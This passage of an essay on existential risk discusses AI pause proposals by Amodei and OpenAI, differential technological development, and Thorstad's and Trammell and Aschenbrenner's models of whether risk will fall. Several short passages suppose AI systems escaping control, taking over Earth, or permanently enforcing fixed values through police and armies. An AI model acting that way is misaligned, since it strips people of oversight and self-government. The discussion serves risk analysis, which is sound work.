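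The waiting period would matter most if AI started to improve itself very quickly. Suppose a model can design its successor in 180 days without human help. A 60-day wait would lengthen each generation to 240 days and slow progress to three-quarters of its former speed. If the model needed only 30 days, the same wait would lengthen each generation to 90 days and slow progress to a third of its former speed. However quickly models could design their successors, a 60-day wait would allow no more than about six generations a year. Companies might avoid the wait by making many small improvements, so regulators would need a clear definition of "much more capable".

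Anthropic has started to follow a weaker version of this rule. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company has adopted an experimental 14-day wait, postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and moved staff from improving its models' abilities to making them safer. These are real sacrifices, but six weeks is about a ninth of a year, and Amodei had said in September that a year or two would make a large difference. UA.News adds that smaller-scale research has continued during the delay.

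In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi criticizes Amodei's older "race to the top" strategy, in which Anthropic stays near the front so that rivals copy its safety practices. Thezvi objects that the strategy also encourages rivals to build more powerful AI sooner, and considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

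OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes compared with people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved. Diario TI points out that the proposal relies on an agreement between companies and does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

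OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Lower scores are better, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 10 equally likely words. But OpenAI's chief scientist admits that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore keep to a limit on perplexity while making its systems much more powerful. A 1972 arms control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem. It limited the number of missile launchers but not warheads, and both sides then put more warheads on each missile.

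### Building the protection first

Institutions might not need to control every dangerous technology if people developed the protections first. In 2002, Bostrom proposed delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he called differential technological development. In Foreign Affairs, MacAskill gives the example of restricting biological research that could lead to weapons while paying for wastewater monitoring, which can detect a disease in a city's sewage before doctors notice an outbreak.

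Early detection is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If the number of infections doubles every three days, finding the disease 21 days sooner means finding it seven doublings earlier, when there are

2^7 = 128

times fewer infections. Health workers might then be able to trace and isolate everyone who had caught it. The monitoring works in the same way whether the pathogen came from a terrorist, a careless laboratory or a bat, so it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Someone still has to pay for it and act on the results.

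Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguish three kinds of protective technology. Some make a dangerous technology safer, as electronic locks do for nuclear weapons. Others defend people against it, as wastewater monitoring does. The third kind replaces it, providing the same benefit with less risk, as the substitutes for CFCs did.

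The possible gain is large even if nobody's morals improve. Suppose that a new weapon will be available in 2030, that a full defence against it will follow in 2040, and that the chance of a disaster in between is 2% a year. The total risk is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

If people delay the weapon by three years and finish the defence three years sooner, they are exposed for only four years, and the risk falls to about 8%. The calculation assumes the defence works completely, though few defences do.

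The policy is harder to apply because people may not know in advance which inventions are protective. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an AI program that they used to design new medicines. To protect patients, it normally penalised molecules that were likely to be poisonous. When they changed it to reward toxicity instead, it suggested 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX. Safety research on AI raises similar doubts, because training a model to follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, which attracts customers and investment. Some cases are fairly clear, however. Better masks and ventilation would help against many airborne diseases and would be of little use to an attacker.

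Rivals might also refuse to wait, which is a serious problem for any plan to delay a weapon but a much smaller one for the other half of the policy, speeding up protective technology. A government can pay for vaccines, disease monitoring or safer computer systems without anyone else's agreement, and it benefits even if its rivals do nothing. Differential technological development therefore requires less trust than a treaty, especially when the protection is cheap.

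### The case against slowing down

People also die when technology is delayed. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a third of those deaths, postponing it by a year would lead to about 20 million deaths that it could have prevented.

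Those 20 million deaths would be 0.25% of the world's 8 billion people. If only people now alive matter, a year's delay is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. Someone who accepts the AI researchers' median estimate of 5% should therefore support the delay if it would remove more than a twentieth of the risk. The median sceptic in the 2023 project put the risk at 0.12%, so they would not find the delay worthwhile even if it removed the risk completely. Much of the disagreement about slowing down may therefore come from different estimates of the risk, not from different moral values.

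The calculation leaves out two things that favour delay. Many of the people AI would save are old and would gain fewer years than a child would lose in an extinction. It also doesn't count the generations who would never be born. But it favours delay in assuming that companies and governments would use the extra year well. If researchers learned nothing about safety in that year, the same 20 million people would still die and the danger would be almost unchanged.

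A slowdown could also concentrate power. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reports that critics fear a freeze would strengthen the leading companies just as others were trying to catch up. Amodei partly answers this objection by proposing rules that apply only to companies at the frontier. But a smaller company would have to meet those rules as soon as its models became good enough to compete, and it might have less money for auditors and lawyers. Voluntary limits negotiated by the leading companies deserve more suspicion than public rules, because the companies could use them to protect their profits.

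The physicist David Deutsch makes a more fundamental case for speed in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He follows Popper in thinking that people make progress by correcting errors, and he argues that all evils come from a lack of knowledge. New problems will always appear, some of them unforeseeable, so a society that stops learning will eventually face one it cannot solve. He also thinks open societies can stay ahead of their enemies because they are better at creating knowledge. On this view, caution is dangerous because the people who urge it wrongly assume that the present is safe.

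Deutsch is right that humanity could not survive for ever at its present level of knowledge. But this counts much less against a short delay than against permanent stagnation. Ord estimates the risk from all natural dangers at about 1 in 10,000 a century, so ten more years without a defence against them would add only about 1 in 100,000. A delay that made dangerous AI or engineered pathogens even slightly safer could easily be worth that added risk. Deutsch's argument also depends on people surviving their errors long enough to correct them. Someone who shares his faith in knowledge could still want researchers to learn how to control a dangerous technology before companies release it.

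Temporary restrictions can last longer than anyone intended. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries, and in 2000 scientists announced that they had engineered "golden rice", which contains a source of the vitamin. No country allowed farmers to grow it commercially until the Philippines did in 2021, and a court there stopped them in 2024. Some of the delay was technical, since the first version contained too little of the nutrient, but regulation and public opposition added years. Amodei's proposed waiting period for AI is partly protected against such delays, because it would end after 60 to 90 days unless an agency extended it.

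## Whether risk would stay low once humanity matured

A waiting period may help humanity handle one dangerous invention, but others will follow. Many people who argue that moral development must keep pace with technology believe that existential risk is high now but will become very low, and stay low, if humanity survives the next few centuries. Much of the case for putting existential risk ahead of almost every other problem depends on this belief, which is called the time of perils hypothesis.

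### From Sagan to Ord

The name comes from Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot*, he imagined that on many worlds an intelligent species discovers science and suddenly gains the power to destroy itself. Some of these species "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive, while others are less lucky or less prudent and die out. He thought the survivors would also have to settle other worlds to stay alive. Parfit wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that people now live in "the hinge of history", and that humanity will survive its most dangerous period if they act wisely over the next few centuries. He too expected later generations to be able to spread through the galaxy.

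Ord builds a plan on this idea in *The Precipice*. He wants humanity first to reach what he calls existential security, where risk is low and stays low. It would then begin a "long reflection", taking centuries if necessary to work out what kind of future would be best before trying to create it. During that time, people would put off choices they could not reverse, such as redesigning human nature. The plan works only if the safety lasts. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have less than a 50% chance of completing four centuries of reflection.

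### How much the later fall in risk matters

Thorstad, who also criticised the argument that AI would seek power, examined the hypothesis in *High risk, low reward*. He starts with a simple model from Ord, in which each century of human life is worth *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. Humanity gets the value of the first century if it survives that century, the value of the second if it survives both, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

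*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If existential risk is 20% a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one, compared with 999 if the risk is 0.1% a century.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* but cannot affect later centuries. Their chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving is worth *v* for the century itself and *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything afterwards, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The gain is

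*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth, to 18%, is therefore worth 0.1*v*, exactly as much as cutting a 2% risk by a tenth. The cut is larger when the risk is higher, but there is less of a future to protect. This is awkward for anyone who thinks both that the risk is very high and that reducing it is worth vastly more than ending poverty.

Thorstad considers ways to avoid this result. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every century would be worth only about 0.56*v*. A one-tenth cut in this century alone is worth more if later centuries are more valuable than this one. The gain is 0.5*v* if the value of each century grows linearly, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, and 4.5*v* if it grows with the square of the number of centuries. It is 60.5*v* if value grows with the cube, as it might if people settled the galaxy in every direction at a constant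 speed. Fast enough growth could make the cut very valuable even if risk never fell in later centuries. But Thorstad doubts that such an expansion will begin soon, and a long wait at 20% risk per century would remove most of the benefit.

A later fall in risk can have a similar effect without any growth. If the risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries and then drops to a lower level, *s*, the same cut is worth

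*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*

The first part is the gain during the dangerous centuries, and the second is the gain from being more likely to reach the safe ones. With two centuries at 20% followed by 0.1% for ever, a 10% cut is worth 0.036*v* plus 15.98*v*, or about 16*v*. That is 160 times as much as when the risk never falls. (Thorstad's text gives a value of 160 centuries for this case, but his own formula and table give 16.)

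| Risk per century after the danger | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* |

The dangerous period has to be short and the safety afterwards almost complete. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who has the same chance every day for a year. The first should try hard to stay alive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she might do better to enjoy the time she has left.

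People can accept all this and still not need to be sure that risk will fall. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of a two-century time of perils, and otherwise expects 20% risk for ever, should value the cut at

0.1 × 16*v* + 0.9 × 0.1*v* ≈ 1.7*v*

This is still 17 times its value if the risk is certain never to fall. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, gives 10^52 as an example of how many people might live in the future. If so many lives are at stake, even a tiny chance of lasting safety could account for most of the expected value.

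But then the answer depends on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate. Thorstad declines to give one because he does not think he has adequate grounds. Humanity's long survival suggests that risk was low until recently, but this is equally consistent with risk falling again and with it staying high. Any confidence that risk will fall therefore has to come from knowing what would reduce it.

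### Growing wiser

Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser. Thorstad replies that neither explains why wisdom would increase so much, or how it would reduce the risk by so much. A fall in risk from 20% to 0.1% per century is a 200-fold reduction.

Thorstad considers unity, one of the civilisational virtues on Ord's list. A united humanity would care about everyone's survival, whereas each country now cares mainly about its own people. He says that many countries already have at least 5% of the world's population, so unity could make survival at most 20 times as important to them. But only India and China have that many people. For Israel, which also has nuclear weapons, survival would become about 800 times as important.

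Thorstad's calculation also assumes that risk falls only in proportion to how much people care. But in the earlier example of two states racing to build a weapon, a modest change in motives could end the race. Lasting safety, however, would require the same success with every dangerous technology anyone ever invents.

Thorstad also doubts that humanity will become patient enough. Governments can appoint commissioners to represent future generations, but he expects voters to reject a political system much more patient than they are. Israel's parliament created such a commissioner in 2001 and let the post lapse after one five-year term.

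### Settling other worlds

If people lived on several planets, a disaster on one might spare the others. Suppose there are five settlements, each with an independent 20% chance of destruction in a century. The chance that all five perish in the same century is

0.2^5 ≈ 0.03%

That would be safe enough for the time of perils hypothesis, as long as the survivors rebuilt what they had lost. But if there were also a 1% chance per century of a disaster that reached every settlement, such as a war between them or a hostile AI system, the total risk could not fall below 1%, however many more settlements people built. The table shows that a 10% cut in today's risk would then be worth only 1.6*v*.

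Thorstad thinks the worst dangers are those that could spread from Earth to settlements on other planets. Distance protects people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural dangers make up a tiny part of Ord's estimate of the total risk. An AI system that had taken over the Earth could probably reach Mars, and so could terrorists with a pathogen. Settlements around distant stars would have years of warning, because nothing travels faster than light, but humanity probably won't build them for thousands of years. Some writers also fear that expansion into space would lead to new wars.

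Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, criticises Thorstad's treatment of space but shares some of his pessimism. He suspects that humanity is doomed in the long run without a "real game-changer", because dealing with one danger at a time will not be enough. That is a good reason to keep space settlement as a long-term aim, but it does not make settlement likely within the two or three centuries that matter most.

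### Relying on safe AI

Bostrom has suggested that advanced AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. Thorstad leaves this possibility out of his paper because it raises too many other questions. A safe and very capable system might design vaccines faster than anyone could design diseases, and check whether governments were keeping their treaties. Unlike moral education or interstellar travel, it could arrive within decades and be powerful enough to reduce several risks at once.

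Humanity would first have to survive building the system, a step Ord considers the greatest danger of the century. The system would also have to remain safe as people improved or replaced it. If each new version had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one of 100 versions escaped would be almost 10%. Like Bostrom's Panopticon, the system could also help whoever controlled it to rule forever.

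### Becoming rich enough to want safety

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), an earlier version of his paper, Thorstad wrote that the best argument for the hypothesis probably comes from economics. Industrialising societies often pollute more at first, then less as people grow richer and become willing to pay for cleaner air. Economists call this pattern an environmental Kuznets curve. The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs an investment fund focused on AI, argue that existential risk could rise and then fall in the same way.

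Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, describe a world with a level of technology *A*. People could consume everything that technology makes possible, but they choose to consume only a share *x* and give up the rest for safety, by paying for protection or banning dangerous products. In their model,

consumption = *A* × *x*

yearly risk = *d* × *A*^α × *x*^β

where *d* is a constant, α measures how fast technology raises the risk, and β measures how well sacrifices reduce it. In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and *x* stays the same, the risk doubles too. But if people keep their consumption at its old level, *x* falls by half, and the risk is multiplied by

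2 × (1/2)² = 1/2

They live as well as before and face half the danger.

Whether they would choose this depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, which economists measure with γ. Each time consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar is divided by 2^γ, so it halves if γ is 1 and falls by almost two-thirds if γ is 1.5, the figure in the simulation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1. If γ is 1 or less, people keep preferring more consumption to more safety, and the risk falls too slowly or stops falling. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that β is greater than α. Otherwise, people could stay safe only by eventually giving up almost all consumption.

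Most estimates of γ are above 1, so that condition is plausible. Nobody has measured α or β for existential risk. Aschenbrenner warned in the first version of the paper that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and safety research soon yields diminishing returns.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, which begins in 1949, the present risk is about 0.1% a year. The risk peaks at just under 0.2% a year in about 2049, then declines forever, and humanity has roughly a 65% chance of never destroying itself. By their formula, the risk eventually halves only about every 170 years, so it would take more than a thousand years to fall to 0.1% per century. Humanity has a good chance of surviving that long because the risk is never as high as Thorstad's 20% per century and keeps falling after the peak. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the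 figures to make the curve easy to see, so these dates are not forecasts.

The model also gives a reason to want faster progress. If technology jumped ahead by ten years, humanity would skip ten dangerous years, and its chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. If technology stopped advancing for good, any remaining risk, however small, would eventually destroy humanity.

Thorstad made three main objections to Aschenbrenner's first version. Aschenbrenner treated consumption as the source of danger, although the pathogens and AI systems that worry people most come from technology. He assumed that people could buy safety, although some protective inventions, like the asteroid deflection system that Sagan opposed, are dangerous themselves. He also assumed that society would spend its resources in the best possible way.

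Trammell and Aschenbrenner answered the first objection in their later model by making technology raise the risk. The third objection still applies, because a single planner in the model chooses how much the whole world spends on safety. Real countries prefer to let others pay, and Ord estimated in 2020 that the world spent only about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure leaves out a lot, including what people give up because of safety regulations. Even a total a hundred times higher would be only about a ten-thousandth of world economic output.

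Wealth may not reduce the risk when countries fear each other. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's first version, pointed out that a government afraid of conquest may pay for dangerous weapons however rich its people are. The United States and the Soviet Union both became much richer between 1950 and 1980 while they built tens of thousands of warheads. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) warn that the risk may never fall if countries fail to coordinate, or if an AI system's values become fixed before people understand the danger.

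Trammell and Aschenbrenner also acknowledge that faster progress, which shortens the time people spend with dangerous technology, may not help if the danger comes from developing new technology. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies this distinction to AI. It calls the danger of running systems at a given level "state hazard" and the danger of moving quickly to a higher level "step hazard". A pause stops step hazard but not state hazard. In the paper's main scenario, AI has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody slows its development. Half the hazard comes from each source, and three-quarters of the total falls in the last three months of rapid progress.

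These figures are assumptions, but they show why the effect predicted by the economic argument might come too late for AI. People would hardly become rich enough in three months to want much more safety. A year of safety research would cut later hazards by about 64% in the same model. If that year came before the rapid progress began, and the wait were safe, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 39%.

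In their December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) ask which growth rate would minimize total risk. They conclude that it is usually above zero and could easily be high, because some risky technologies already exist and people need new ones to control them. Like Deutsch's argument, this is mainly a reason not to stop technology permanently. They also support targeted safety measures that slow general progress only a little.

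### Slipping back

Even if wisdom, wealth or AI reduced the risk, it might rise again, because moral progress can be reversed. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, but Napoleon restored it in 1802, and it remained legal until 1848. If Buchanan and Powell are right that people become more hostile to outsiders when they feel threatened, a relapse is most likely during a crisis, when it would do the most harm.

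Occasional relapses would destroy most of the value of a safe future. Suppose that the risk falls to 0.1% after two dangerous centuries, but returns to 20% in every tenth century because people lose their restraint. Once the danger had first passed, humanity could expect about 47 more centuries, compared with 999 without relapses. A 10% cut in today's risk would be worth about 0.8*v* instead of 16*v*.

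This is a reason to build institutions that careless or frightened people cannot easily dismantle. But permanent institutions would also preserve their designers' mistakes. In 1884 and 1885, diplomats from the leading powers met in Berlin to agree on rules for colonising Africa, without inviting any Africans. Many of them thought they were spreading civilisation. If they had made their rules permanent, they might have prevented the First World War, but colonial rule might never have ended.

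No group has yet been able to fix its values permanently, because rulers die and their successors change course. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could make this possible, because an AI system could store an exact description of someone's values, make many copies of it and correct any copy that changed. If such systems controlled the police and the army, they might enforce those values for millions of years. The argument assumes that people could build systems that reliably follow such a description, which nobody yet knows how to do.

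Ord's long reflection is meant to prevent this kind of mistake by delaying permanent choices until people have thought about them. Robin Hanson called the idea crazy in 2021. He objected that a world government would have to stop anyone from making a large change before the reflection was over, and that such a government might never give up its power. His objection is strongest if everyone has to wait for a final answer. Countries could instead agree on a few firm prohibitions, such as a ban on making pathogens that could kill billions, and keep trying different ways of life in the meantime. They would still need someone to enforce the prohibitions for longer than any government has lasted.

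### Reasons that do not depend on the distant future

The gain of 0.1*v* in Thorstad's simplest case is a tenth of the value of everything that happens to humanity in a century, or about ten years of life for everyone on Earth. It seems small only compared with the enormous figures that some people expect. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk could be quite valuable, and that some measures may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today.

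Suppose a programme lowers the chance of extinction this century from 1% to 0.9%. With 8 billion people alive, that prevents 8 million deaths on average. Many of those people would die of something else before the disaster came, so perhaps 4 million is a fairer figure. The most effective global health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so they would need $20 billion to save 4 million people. The programme would be at least as good a use of money if it cost no more than that.

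Governments put a much higher price on their own citizens' lives. American agencies use more than $10 million per life when they decide whether a safety rule is worthwhile. The same programme would save about 170,000 Americans on average, so by that standard the United States alone should be willing to pay about $1.7 trillion for it. Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley made a similar calculation and concluded that the American government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if it ignores later generations.

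But these reasons support some ways of reducing the risk more than others. Wastewater monitoring protects living people and would also help against pandemics far too small to cause extinction. A bunker from which 10,000 survivors could rebuild civilisation would save only about one living person in 800,000. It would be a very good investment if the survivors' descendants had a long and safe future, but a poor one if another disaster was likely to kill them within a few centuries.
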